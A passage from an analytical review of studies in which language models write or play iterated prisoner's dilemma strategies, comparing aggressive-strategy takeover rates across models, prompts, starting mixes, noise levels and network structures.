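In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's default aggressive strategies took over in 14% of noiseless runs that began with four aggressive players out of 12, and in 66% of those that began with eight. The same change raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4% to 36%. Some of this rise would occur even if scores did not matter, because a type that starts with more players has more chances to take over. The rest depends on how the strategies score against one another, which varies widely between models and prompts.

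### How to read a takeover rate

If scores made no difference, aggressors would take over in 33% of runs when they start with four players and in 67% when they start with eight. An aggressive majority of eight that takes over in 59% of runs therefore does worse than chance.

The fixation formula shows how far a given disadvantage pushes the rate below the baseline. Suppose the other players always outscore the aggressors by the same percentage, whatever the mix:

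| Lead of the other players | Aggressors take over from 4 of 12 | From 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 20% | 14% | 42% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |

If the other players' lead over aggressors stayed constant, a takeover rate of 14% from four aggressors would imply a rate of 42% from eight. ChatGPT-4o's rate from eight is much higher, at 66%, because that lead disappears as aggressors become more common. Comparing rates from two starting mixes can therefore show whether the lead changes with the mix, which neither rate shows alone.

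### Ten models from two starting mixes

In his first study, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the 2025 protocol with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He kept the three prompts and both starting mixes, with and without noise, for a total of 48 conditions. He ran the Moran process 500 times in each condition instead of 100.

Zúñiga Bolívar's second study used the same protocol for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The models wrote 1,800 strategies in all, including separate sets for the noisy games, for $39.90. All the prompts were in English. He had planned to use Kimi K2.6, but it took almost five minutes and 14 cents per strategy, compared with 80 seconds and 0.4 cents for K2.5.

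The table gives the percentage of noiseless runs that ended with an all-aggressive population, first from an equal start (4:4:4) and then from an aggressive majority (8:2:2). The first two rows come from the 2025 study.

| Model | Default prompt | Prose prompt | Refine prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 → 66 | 13 → 35 | 19 → 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 → 36 | 14 → 41 | 16 → 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 12 | 5 → 32 | 23 → 59 |
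| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 24 | 24 → 65 | 21 → 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 → 36 | 19 → 60 | 27 → 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 → 22 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 → 37 | 13 → 48 | 16 → 44 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 → 19 | 14 → 36 | 12 → 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 17 | 18 → 57 | 13 → 38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 → 45 | 21 → 70 | 23 → 55 |

Over the 30 combinations, the aggressors' average rate rises from 13% with an equal start to 43% with an aggressive majority, while the baseline rises from 33% to 67%. Aggressors fall short of the baseline in every combination with an equal start, and in all but one with an aggressive majority. The exception is GLM-5.1 with the prose prompt, which reaches 70%, within sampling error of the 67% baseline.

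Starting from an aggressive majority also separates the models more clearly. The rates then range from 12% to 70%, compared with 1% to 27% from an equal start. For example, with the default prompt, the strategy sets from ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reach 14% from an equal start, but 66% and 36% from an aggressive majority.

This weakens one of Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusions. He calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet indistinguishable under the default prompt, and takes this as a sign that the disposition of Anthropic's models is stable across generations. Their aggressors do take over at similar rates from an equal start, 2% and 4%. But from an aggressive majority, the older model's aggressors take over 36% of the time and the newer model's 12%, a gap much too large to be sampling error.

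The prompt seems to matter at least as much as the developer, which he concludes is the strongest correlate of the outcome. Averaged over his first four models, the rate from an aggressive majority is 24% with the default prompt and 51% with each of the other two. Averaged over prompts, the four models range from 32% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Chinese models also differ from one another. From an equal start with the default prompt, four of the six pairwise differences are significant. Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the models into a pair that resists takeover (Kimi and Qwen) and a pair prone to it (DeepSeek and GLM). The average takeover rate in this condition is 5% for both the four Chinese models and his four Western ones, so he argues against treating Chinese models as a bloc. His case against a bloc is strong, but the evidence for the two pairs is weaker. With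 the prose prompt and an aggressive majority, Kimi's aggressors take over more often than DeepSeek's (57% against 48%). Averaged over all three prompts from that start, GLM stands apart at 57%, compared with 43% for DeepSeek, 37% for Kimi and 33% for Qwen.

### Why some strategies hold out against an aggressive majority

When eight of the 12 players are aggressors, each of the other four meets eight aggressors and only three players of its own kind. It can still come out ahead if it earns more against an aggressor than aggressors earn against each other, or if it earns enough in the three matches with its own kind.

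The table gives the published payoffs per round for ten strategy sets and the scores they produce in the first step from a starting population of 8:2:2. As before, the 2026 rows use Zúñiga Bolívar's cooperative payoffs for the neutral strategies too.

| Strategies | Aggressor v. aggressor | Others v. aggressor | Others v. others | Aggressor's score at 8:2:2 | Others' score at 8:2:2 | Aggressive takeovers |
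|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 1.00 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5, default | 1.07 | 1.88 | 3.00 | 1.37 | 2.18 | 17% |
| Qwen3-Max, default | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 1.23 | 1.24 | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.72 | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.98 | 1.51 | 1.86 | 36% |
| GLM-5.1, default | 1.75 | 1.76 | 3.00 | 1.79 | 2.10 | 45% |
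| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 2.43 | 2.77 | 2.96 | 2.55 | 2.82 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 1.29 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 65% |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.99 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 66% |
| GLM-5.1, prose | 1.54 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 70% |

The most resistant sets, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi, have both advantages. Their aggressive strategies almost never cooperate with each other, so they earn only about 1 point per round. Against a cooperative opponent, the same strategies cooperate in about 29% of rounds, which raises the opponent's payoff to almost 1.9.

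Qwen's 25 aggressors are simpler, defecting in every round against every opponent. The other strategies stop cooperating with them almost at once, and both sides then earn 1 point a round. The others can therefore resist the aggressors only because they earn 3 points a round with each other. In matches of 1,000 rounds, very few of them are needed to do so. Even two among ten aggressors would average 1.18 points to the aggressors' 1.00.

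Aggressors do best when the strategies they meet tolerate exploitation. GLM's cooperative strategies from the prose prompt earn only 1.17 points per round against an aggressor, and the aggressor earns 2.12. Each unanswered defection opens a gap of 5 points, so the aggressors' unanswered defections must exceed their opponents' by about 19% of all rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies from the prose prompt earn 0.985 against aggressors, slightly less than they would by always defecting.

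The refined strategies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 come close to the baseline for a different reason. The aggressors cooperate so much that the attitudes have become similar, and at 8:2:2 the others outscore them by only 11%. Selection is therefore weak, and the starting shares largely decide the result.

A takeover by aggressors also lowers payoffs less when the aggressors cooperate. A population made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressors earns 1.00 per round with the default prompt and 2.43 with the refine prompt. Starting from an aggressive majority, aggressors take over in 12% of runs with the default prompt and 59% with the refine prompt, but the average final payoff, weighted by how often each end state occurs, is about 2.7 points with both.

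### Changing the opponents of a model that plays move by move

In the strategy-writing studies, the starting mix affects which strategies survive, but each strategy stays fixed. A model that chooses each move can also behave differently when its opponents do. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in three tournaments with a 10% termination probability: the standard field of 12 types, the same field with a Random player added back in each phase (called mutation in the paper), and the all-model run described earlier, where the only other players were Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random.

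| | Standard field | Random put back | All-model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moves | 85.2% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, all moves | 87.6% | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, all moves | Not entered | Not entered | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, after being exploited | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, after being exploited | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, after being exploited | Not entered | Not entered | 62.6% |

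Both models that played in all three runs had their highest cooperation rates in the all-model run. Claude matched their rates in that run but had not played in an earlier one. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini cooperates once it detects that its opponents are not simple programs.

Gemini may have cooperated more in the all-model run simply because its opponents defected less. In both that run and the standard field, it cooperated after 99.2% of mutually cooperative rounds and seldom after any other kind of round. If its opponents defect less, more of its moves follow mutual cooperation, so its overall cooperation rate rises without any change in how it responds. A rise from about 84% to 92% in the share of moves that follow mutual cooperation would account for nearly all the difference in its cooperation rate between the two runs. The prompt contained only the rules, the termination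 probability and the match history, so Gemini had no direct information about what kind of opponent it faced. GPT-4o mini did respond differently in the all-model run, forgiving exploitation three times as often as in the standard field.

Claude's forgiveness cost it little in this field, and it finished with five of the 20 players. The field contained no strategy that always defects, however. Against such an opponent, a player that cooperates with probability s after being exploited and d after mutual defection settles at a cooperation rate of

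d / (1 − s + d)

Claude's rates of s = 0.626 and d = 0.397 imply that it would cooperate with a constant defector in 51% of rounds. The defector would then average 3.06 points per round, slightly more than a player gets from mutual cooperation, while Claude would average 0.49. The defector would average 1.94 points against GPT-4o mini and 1.57 against Gemini. Adding a few such defectors would therefore hurt Claude most, provided it kept responding this way.

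The run with a Random player put back ended with more varied survivors than the standard run. Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat finished with four players each, and Gemini, Gradual and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with three each. (The paper's text gives Gemini four, but its population table lists three.) In the standard run, Bayesian finished with seven and Generous Tit for Tat with two. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this variety to constant noise, which they think favours strategies that punish defection but quickly return to cooperation.

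The population tables do not support that explanation well. Over the five phases, the run with replacement had 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 Random players, while the standard run had 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Players met Random about equally often in both. With only one run of each kind, the difference between seven Bayesian players and four may be chance variation between two runs of nearly the same tournament.

### The 240-strategy field

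Results may depend on who takes part even when the field is very large. Singh and colleagues played each language model against 240 classical strategies, with 20 random seeds per pairing, and report that the models matched or beat the best of them. The models settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative opponents and moved towards defection against frequent defectors.

But a large field still gives each kind of opponent a particular weight. Here the weights depend on which strategies programmers had contributed to the collection, and the paper tests no other selection or weighting. It also does not name the models, and it measures success mainly by wins and score margins, which favour players that defect. Its table of behaviour for the classical strategies lists Suspicious Tit for Tat as forgiving every defection, which is impossible because by definition it forgives none.

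One of its experiments changes the opponent mid-match. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The paper contradicts itself on how quickly models adjust compared with people. Its introduction describes the models as slower, but in its results table the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and ten human participants in 5.4.

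### What happens in larger groups

In the group games of the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, where no player can single out a defector, outcomes depend on the number of players as well as the population mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies per game, 9,216 in all. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective, so that the results would not depend on one word. The results still partly depended on wording in the common pool game, where all three models responded to the word "collective" itself with strategies closer to the selfish set than to those from the other three synonyms.

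Before adding selection, the researchers measured how each model's collective and selfish strategies perform when they play together. They formed groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 players, varied the number of collective strategies from none to all, and drew 200 random groups for each mix. Each game lasted 20 rounds. Welfare is on the same 0–100% scale as before.

- In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapses when the collective share falls to around 40%. Gemini's holds up even in all-selfish groups, because its selfish strategies often cooperate in the first round.
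- In the collective risk game, welfare is highest when about half the group contributes. Claude's groups do well with about 40% collective strategies, GPT's need about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Below those shares, larger groups deteriorate faster.
- In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four do well with any mix, but in groups of 64 even an all-collective group reaches only 50%. Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups do well at every size.

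The composition of a group therefore decides a great deal, but the share at which cooperation fails depends on the model and the game.

Welfare fell steeply with group size when users copied one another under the Fermi rule. The table adds the most common types at the main setting, β = 1.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Most common types in groups of 4 | Most common types in groups of 64 |
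|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | Gemini selfish (27%), Claude selfish (24%) | GPT selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | GPT selfish (38%), Claude selfish (31%) | GPT selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | Gemini collective (43%), Gemini selfish (41%) | Claude selfish (38%), GPT selfish (29%) |

The 23% in the collective risk game is no better than universal defection, which scores 24% on this scale. The worst total in that game arises when 31 of 64 players contribute and just miss the threshold, which is worse than if nobody contributes.

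Two features of the public goods game explain most of its fall from 65% to 4%. Each contributed point is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back 2/n of a point in a group of n. A contributor therefore loses 0.5 points per point contributed in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, although everyone earns twice as much when all contribute as when none do.

Small groups also differ more from one another than large groups do. If 40% of users are collective, about 18% of random groups of four contain at least three collective users, and those groups can earn enough for others to copy their members. In groups of 64, the collective share is nearly always between 28% and 52%, so almost no group is cooperative enough to stand out. Willis and colleagues offer this second explanation, known as group selection, for the better results in small groups.

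The starting shares probably matter much less here than in the Moran runs. A user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random in every generation, so about two or three changes occur per generation among 512 users. A type that dies out can therefore return, which is impossible in the Moran process. The study varies the group size, the selection strength and the number of games, but not the starting shares.

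### Who plays whom

In most of these tournaments, players meet every other player or random partners, but they can instead be placed on a network where they meet only their neighbours. *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarza, 2026) recounts the classical result that selection favours cooperators on a network if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation exceeds the average number of neighbours. Cooperators with few neighbours can form clusters and mostly benefit one another.

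Language models do not seem to follow this pattern reliably. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) placed models on a ring with two, four or six neighbours and set the benefit of cooperating at two, four or six times the cost. By the classical rule, cooperation should hold in three of the nine combinations. People tend to cooperate more on such networks than in well-mixed groups, where anyone can meet anyone, but the models cooperated more in the well-mixed groups and adjusted little to the network.

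*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a multilingual study from 2026, suggests the opposite. In its experiment, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which evolved over 100 generations by copying and mutation. Cooperation survived on every network and in every language. It was highest on scale-free networks, in which a few players have many links and most have few. It fluctuated widely on complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone, and on star networks, where everyone is linked only to one central player. More cooperative strategies tended to score better, except on complete and star networks.

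The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. The ring experiment records how models choose to act, and being in a well-mixed group apparently doesn't discourage them from cooperating. The multilingual experiment also lets successful strategies spread, and in a complete network a successful defector can exploit all 49 other players before its score suffers. Nearly all the tournaments in the earlier sections use the complete network, one of the networks where cooperation was least stable. Results also varied by language, with the French populations the most volatile, the Hindi ones drifting towards defection, and the English ones keeping a balanced mix of strategies.

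*NetworkGames* (2025), which gave its agents different personality types, found that small-world networks also harm stable cooperation. These networks have a few long-range links between otherwise distant players, so defection can spread quickly from one cluster to another. Agents with "thinking" and "feeling" personalities differed sharply, so a network's effect may depend on which agents are in it.

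Teams are another way to restrict who meets whom. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, entered six copies of one model at a time, in three kinds of tournament:

- All six played each other for their personal scores, in 15 matches.
- Two teams of three played only across team lines for the team score, in nine matches.
- All six played each other again, with both the personal and the team score as goals.

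Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning cooperated most when the tournament had both goals, even on their first move against an unknown opponent. Cogito 14B was instead especially cooperative when there was only team competition. The prompt stated a different goal in each tournament, so the design cannot separate the effects of the pairings and the instructions.

### Populations that mix several developers' models

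Each Moran run in the 2025 study and in both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies uses one model, which wrote all the strategies for the players with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed populations to future work and gives the example of a Kimi player meeting a GLM player under selection. The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros and the 2026 group games mix models from different developers, but they use selection rules other than the Moran process.

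The existing payoff tables cannot fill this gap. For example, they show what GLM's aggressors earn from GLM's tolerant cooperators, but not what those aggressors would earn from Claude's cooperators, which may retaliate sooner. The code for the strategies is public, so anyone could run the missing matches without calling a model again.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), from October, comes closest to such a test, in a collective risk game for six players. It seats every pair of five models at the same table, with one to five seats for one model and the rest for the other, at low, moderate and high risk. It then treats each model as a strategy and lets selection act on a population of N players. If i of them use model A, the expected payoff of an A player is

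f(i) = Σₖ H(k − 1; N − 1, i − 1) π(k)

Here π(k) is the average payoff of an A player at a table with k A players, and H is the chance that k − 1 of its five tablemates, drawn at random from the other N − 1 players, also use A. With N = 6 the whole population sits at one table, so k always equals i. With N = 30 the payoff is an average over many possible tables, so the same pair of models can have different prospects in the two populations even if each model plays the same way in both at a table with the same k.

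## What do execution errors do to the outcome?

The takeover rates in the last section come from matches in which every move is carried out as chosen. Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar also ran every condition with 10% noise, and aggressive strategies then took over more often in 59 of 60 comparisons. Averaged over the ten models and three prompts, their takeover rate rose from 13% to 30% with an equal start and from 43% to 65% with an aggressive majority. The rates with noise are close to the neutral baselines of 33% and 67%. Noise helps aggressive strategies partly because of a long-known problem with the strategies that sustain cooperation.

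### Why Tit for Tat breaks down

If an error flips one move while two Tit for Tat players are cooperating, they fall into the same alternating retaliation that an opening defection causes, and it lasts until another error flips a move.

After any round, the pair is in one of four states:

| Last round | Next round without an error | Next round if one move flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Both cooperate | One defects, equally likely to be either player |
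| Only the first player defected | Only the second defects | Both cooperate or both defect, equally likely |
| Only the second player defected | Only the first defects | Both cooperate or both defect, equally likely |
| Both defected | Both defect | One defects, equally likely to be either player |

Errors don't favor any of the four states, so over a long match the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in each. Each player then averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

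The error rate affects only how soon this happens. If ε is the error rate, the expected payoff in round t is

2.25 + s − s²/4, where s = (1 − 2ε)ᵗ

With 1% noise, two Tit for Tat players average 2.94 points per round over ten rounds but 2.29 over 1,000. With 10% noise, they average 2.56 over ten rounds and 2.25 over 1,000. The strategy-writing studies use 1,000 rounds, so their matches are long enough for noise to have its full effect.

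*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that Tit for Tat performs drastically worse even when noise is arbitrarily low. A theoretical study, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), finds the same abrupt change in evolving populations, where any error at all removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation if strategies respond to the opponent's last move in a fixed way.

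### Three ways to repair cooperation

**Generosity** means sometimes cooperating after a defection, as Generous Tit for Tat does. Molander showed that a player can be somewhat generous without making exploitation profitable. With the usual payoffs, the probability of forgiving a defection, g, can be at most one third. An opponent that defects every other round earns 5 when it defects and an average of 3g when it cooperates, which beats steady cooperation only if (5 + 3g)/2 > 3, or g > 1/3. A constant defector averages 1 + 4g per round, which exceeds 3 only when g > 1/2.

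**Contrition** means accepting punishment for one's own mistake. If a contrite Tit for Tat player defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round, as Tit for Tat would, while its partner retaliates. It then cooperates again instead of retaliating in turn, so both players return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

**Win-Stay, Lose-Shift**, also called Pavlov, restores cooperation after a slip without tracking who was at fault. The player who defected by mistake earns 5 and repeats the move, while the partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund promoted this strategy in 1993, a year after their work on generosity.

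The table gives the long-run average when both players use the same strategy.

| Strategy of both players | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving one third | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim Trigger | 1.03 | 1.29 |

A strategy must also cope with noise against players unlike itself. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to noise, and that contrition works even better when they have. A likely reason is that contrition repairs only a player's own errors, while generosity can end a feud whoever started it. If a plain Tit for Tat player defects by mistake against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates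 and the two start the usual alternating defections.

Generosity lowers a player's score when there are many defectors, though. Without noise, a player that forgives at the one-third limit earns 0.67 points per round against a constant defector, which earns 2.33. According to Discover's account of Nowak and Sigmund's work, generous players need help from stricter ones, who later disappear. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has a similar weakness. Against a constant defector, it switches back to cooperation every second round and averages 0.5 points to the defector's 3.

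People seem to recover from errors in similar ways. Frozen Evolution, a book on evolutionary biology, reports an experiment in which 58 first-year students in Bern played for money. Most played roughly like Generous Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, although their rules took several past rounds into account and earned more.

### Randomness that is not a flipped move

Both players see a flipped move, and their payoffs are based on it. Other kinds of randomness can look similar in a tournament's results but have different effects.

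If players misread moves instead, as in Axelrod's noisy replay of his first tournament, the scores of two Tit for Tat players still drift to 2.25 points, because each copies the move it thinks it saw. But contrition no longer helps, because the player who misread the move does not know it made a mistake.

A random opponent does not react to the other player, so the best reply is to always defect. In *Nicer than Humans*, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against random opponents of varying hostility, and favoured cooperation only when the opponent seldom defected. We can infer little from this about how they would treat a cooperative partner who defected by mistake. For the same reason, Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the mix of opponents rather than adding noise when they put a Random player back into the field.

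Language models also add randomness of their own, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Pal and colleagues collected repeated answers from five models, using settings chosen to make the answers fairly consistent. In their first experiment, they told the models only that the game had several rounds. All five cooperated 50 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation, but GPT-5 cooperated 27 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 times after mutual defection. Apart from Gemini's opening move, which was cooperative 41 times, the models' answers varied only after somebody had defected. This randomness could therefore delay the return to cooperation but would not end cooperation that was already established. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence* varies the models' temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are.

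The software can introduce errors too. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program counts a reply it cannot interpret after one retry as a defection. Such errors can only turn cooperation into defection. If these are the only errors, two Tit for Tat players eventually defect for good, because no error can restore cooperation. Matches of ten rounds limit the effect, but frequent errors would still make a model look less cooperative than it is.

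### What a slip would do to models playing move by move

Few studies in which language models choose each move add errors that flip some of those moves. In *Evolving Personalities in Chaos*, Yildirim (2026) evolved strategies under noise, but the strategies are strings of bits, not language models. In *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, the developer cortwave added noise to a small arena of language models after finding the first run too cooperative, but describes the work as a weekend project and not serious research.

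*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to testing a controlled slip, in a game in which players choose quantities and earn profits. The cooperative quantity is 3.75 each, and at 5 each neither player gains by changing alone. When the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the model chose 5. When they then cut it to 2.5, below the cooperative level, the model went back to 3.75. It resumed cooperating after the opponent had made up for a defection, much as contrition requires. The test does not show whether it would have done so without the opponent's concession.

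The answers that Pal and colleagues collected allow a rougher prediction for the prisoner's dilemma. Treated as fixed rules in a long match between two copies, they give these averages:

| Model | After a single flip | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | The exploited player forgives about a quarter of the time | 2.96 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5 | Mutual defection or alternation, then cooperation | 2.94 | 2.62 |
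| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mutual defection, then a slow return to cooperation | 2.78 | 2.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alternation until another flip | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | Mutual defection, almost permanently | 1.04 | 1.37 |

Without errors, all five would average 3 points against copies of themselves, so those matches would not distinguish them. But the prompts did not mention errors, and a model told about them might forgive more.

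### What 10% flips did to written strategies

In the strategy-writing design with the default prompt, noise reduced the average payoff of ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies against each other from 3.00 to 2.62, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.99 to 2.07. Players who always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 with 10% noise. ChatGPT-4o's strategies are about as resilient to noise as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, while Claude's do worse than Tit for Tat.

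Willis and colleagues infer that about half of all rounds between Claude's cooperative strategies were mutual defection. The strategies' average payoff of 2.07 fits this. If both players always intended the same move, they would average 2.89 when trying to cooperate and 1.29 when trying to defect, so 2.07 implies that they were trying to defect about 51% of the time. Claude's strategies often compared their running score with the opponent's, which may have contributed to the defection because one flipped move opens a 5-point gap. With the prose prompt, its cooperative strategies earned 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model understands accidental defections better in a real-world setting.

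The next table gives the takeover rates for each model, averaged over the three prompts. The last column gives the percentage-point fall in all-cooperative outcomes from an equal start, as Zúñiga Bolívar reports it.

| Model | Aggressive takeovers, equal start | Aggressive takeovers, aggressive majority | Fall in cooperative takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 15% → 22% | 50% → 61% | 6 |
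| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% → 23% | 42% → 54% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 27% | 34% → 62% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 32% | 48% → 70% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% → 33% | 53% → 66% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% → 23% | 32% → 59% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% → 40% | 43% → 74% | 14 |
| Qwen3-Max | 9% → 35% | 33% → 67% | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11% → 28% | 37% → 59% | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17% → 37% | 57% → 73% | 11 |

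In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. They also rose in all 12 combinations in his second study, of the Chinese models.

He calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most noise-robust of his first four models because its cooperative outcomes fell by only 6 points on average. That measure depends on how the runs without an aggressive takeover divide between cooperative and neutral strategies, which are nearly interchangeable. Claude is among the most sensitive models when measured by aggressive takeovers. Noise raised its takeover rate by 17 points from an equal start, the same as GPT-5.4 Mini's, and by 28 points from an aggressive majority, the most of the four. With the default prompt and an aggressive majority, the rate rose from 12% to 60%. Claude's cooperative outcomes did not fall with the refine prompt, but only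 there, and its takeover rates with that prompt were already 23% and 59% without noise, leaving little room to rise towards the baseline.

### Does noise hide aggression or narrow the payoff gaps?

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. In a noiseless game, a player who defects after a run of mutual cooperation must have meant to. With noise, the defection may have been an accident, so the other player has less reason to retaliate and a restrained aggressor may get away with more.

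The other explanation is that noise makes everyone's scores more alike. If cooperative players lose much of what they earn from each other, their lead over aggressors shrinks, selection weakens, and the starting shares matter more. Takeover rates then move towards the neutral baseline even though aggression is no more effective.

The 2025 study published payoffs with and without noise, so its results can help isolate the effect of noise. In the table, "lead" means the percentage by which the cooperative and neutral players' average score exceeds the aggressors' average score at the starting population mix.

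| Model and prompt | Lead, equal start | Aggressive takeovers | Lead, aggressive majority | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 19% → 14% | 14% → 16% | 0% → 10% | 66% → 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 13% → 5% | 19% → 28% | 13% → 6% | 49% → 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 22% → 6% | 13% → 23% | 22% → 5% | 35% → 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 65% → 26% | 4% → 15% | 23% → 12% | 36% → 41% |
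| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 20% → 3% | 16% → 37% | 14% → 2% | 50% → 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 17% → 2% | 14% → 17% | 18% → 1% | 41% → 61% |

The lead shrank in 11 of the 12 cases, and takeovers rose in all 11. The exception is ChatGPT-4o's default prompt with an aggressive majority, where the lead grew from zero to 10% and takeovers fell by seven points. With 100 runs, that fall could be chance, but it matches the direction the payoffs predict. Noise cut these aggressors' payoff against each other from 1.81 to 1.52, so they no longer did well when most of the population was aggressive.

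The fixation formula with the noisy payoffs predicts takeover rates of 14–31% from an equal start and 48–65% from an aggressive majority, all below the baseline. Most observed rates are close to these predictions. The clear exception is Claude's prose prompt from an equal start, where the formula predicts 31% and the observed rate was 17%.

These payoffs give less support to masking, the idea that noise hides aggression. If it did, it should widen aggressors' lead over the other players in the matches between them. That lead grew in three of the six combinations and shrank in the other three. The only large increase was for ChatGPT-4o's prose prompt, from 0.22 points per round to about 0.4. The payoff cooperative and neutral players earned from each other fell in all six, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. For both models, aggressive strategies under noise never scored better than cooperative or neutral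 ones against any kind of opponent, yet takeovers still increased.

### The cases that pass the baseline

Narrower gaps can bring aggressors up to the neutral baseline but cannot take them past it. In the two 2026 studies, some went well past. With an error of about two percentage points for 500 runs, 14 of the 48 noisy conditions exceed the baseline by more than two standard errors. Six combinations do so from both starting mixes:

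| Model and prompt | Equal start (baseline 33%) | Aggressive majority (baseline 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, default | 1% → 44% | 19% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, default | 9% → 42% | 37% → 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prose | 13% → 40% | 48% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, refine | 16% → 38% | 44% → 74% |
| GLM-5.1, prose | 21% → 41% | 70% → 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% → 40% | 65% → 77% |

(Zúñiga Bolívar's first paper counts two noisy conditions above the 67% baseline, but its table has a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the prose prompt at 70%. That one is within sampling error.)

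In these six combinations, aggressors must be outscoring the other players over much of the range. A constant lead of about 8% would produce Qwen's two rates, and one of about 6% would produce DeepSeek's with the default prompt. A narrower gap alone can't explain how Qwen's aggressors, which always defected and trailed far behind without noise, gained the advantage.

### Two changes at once

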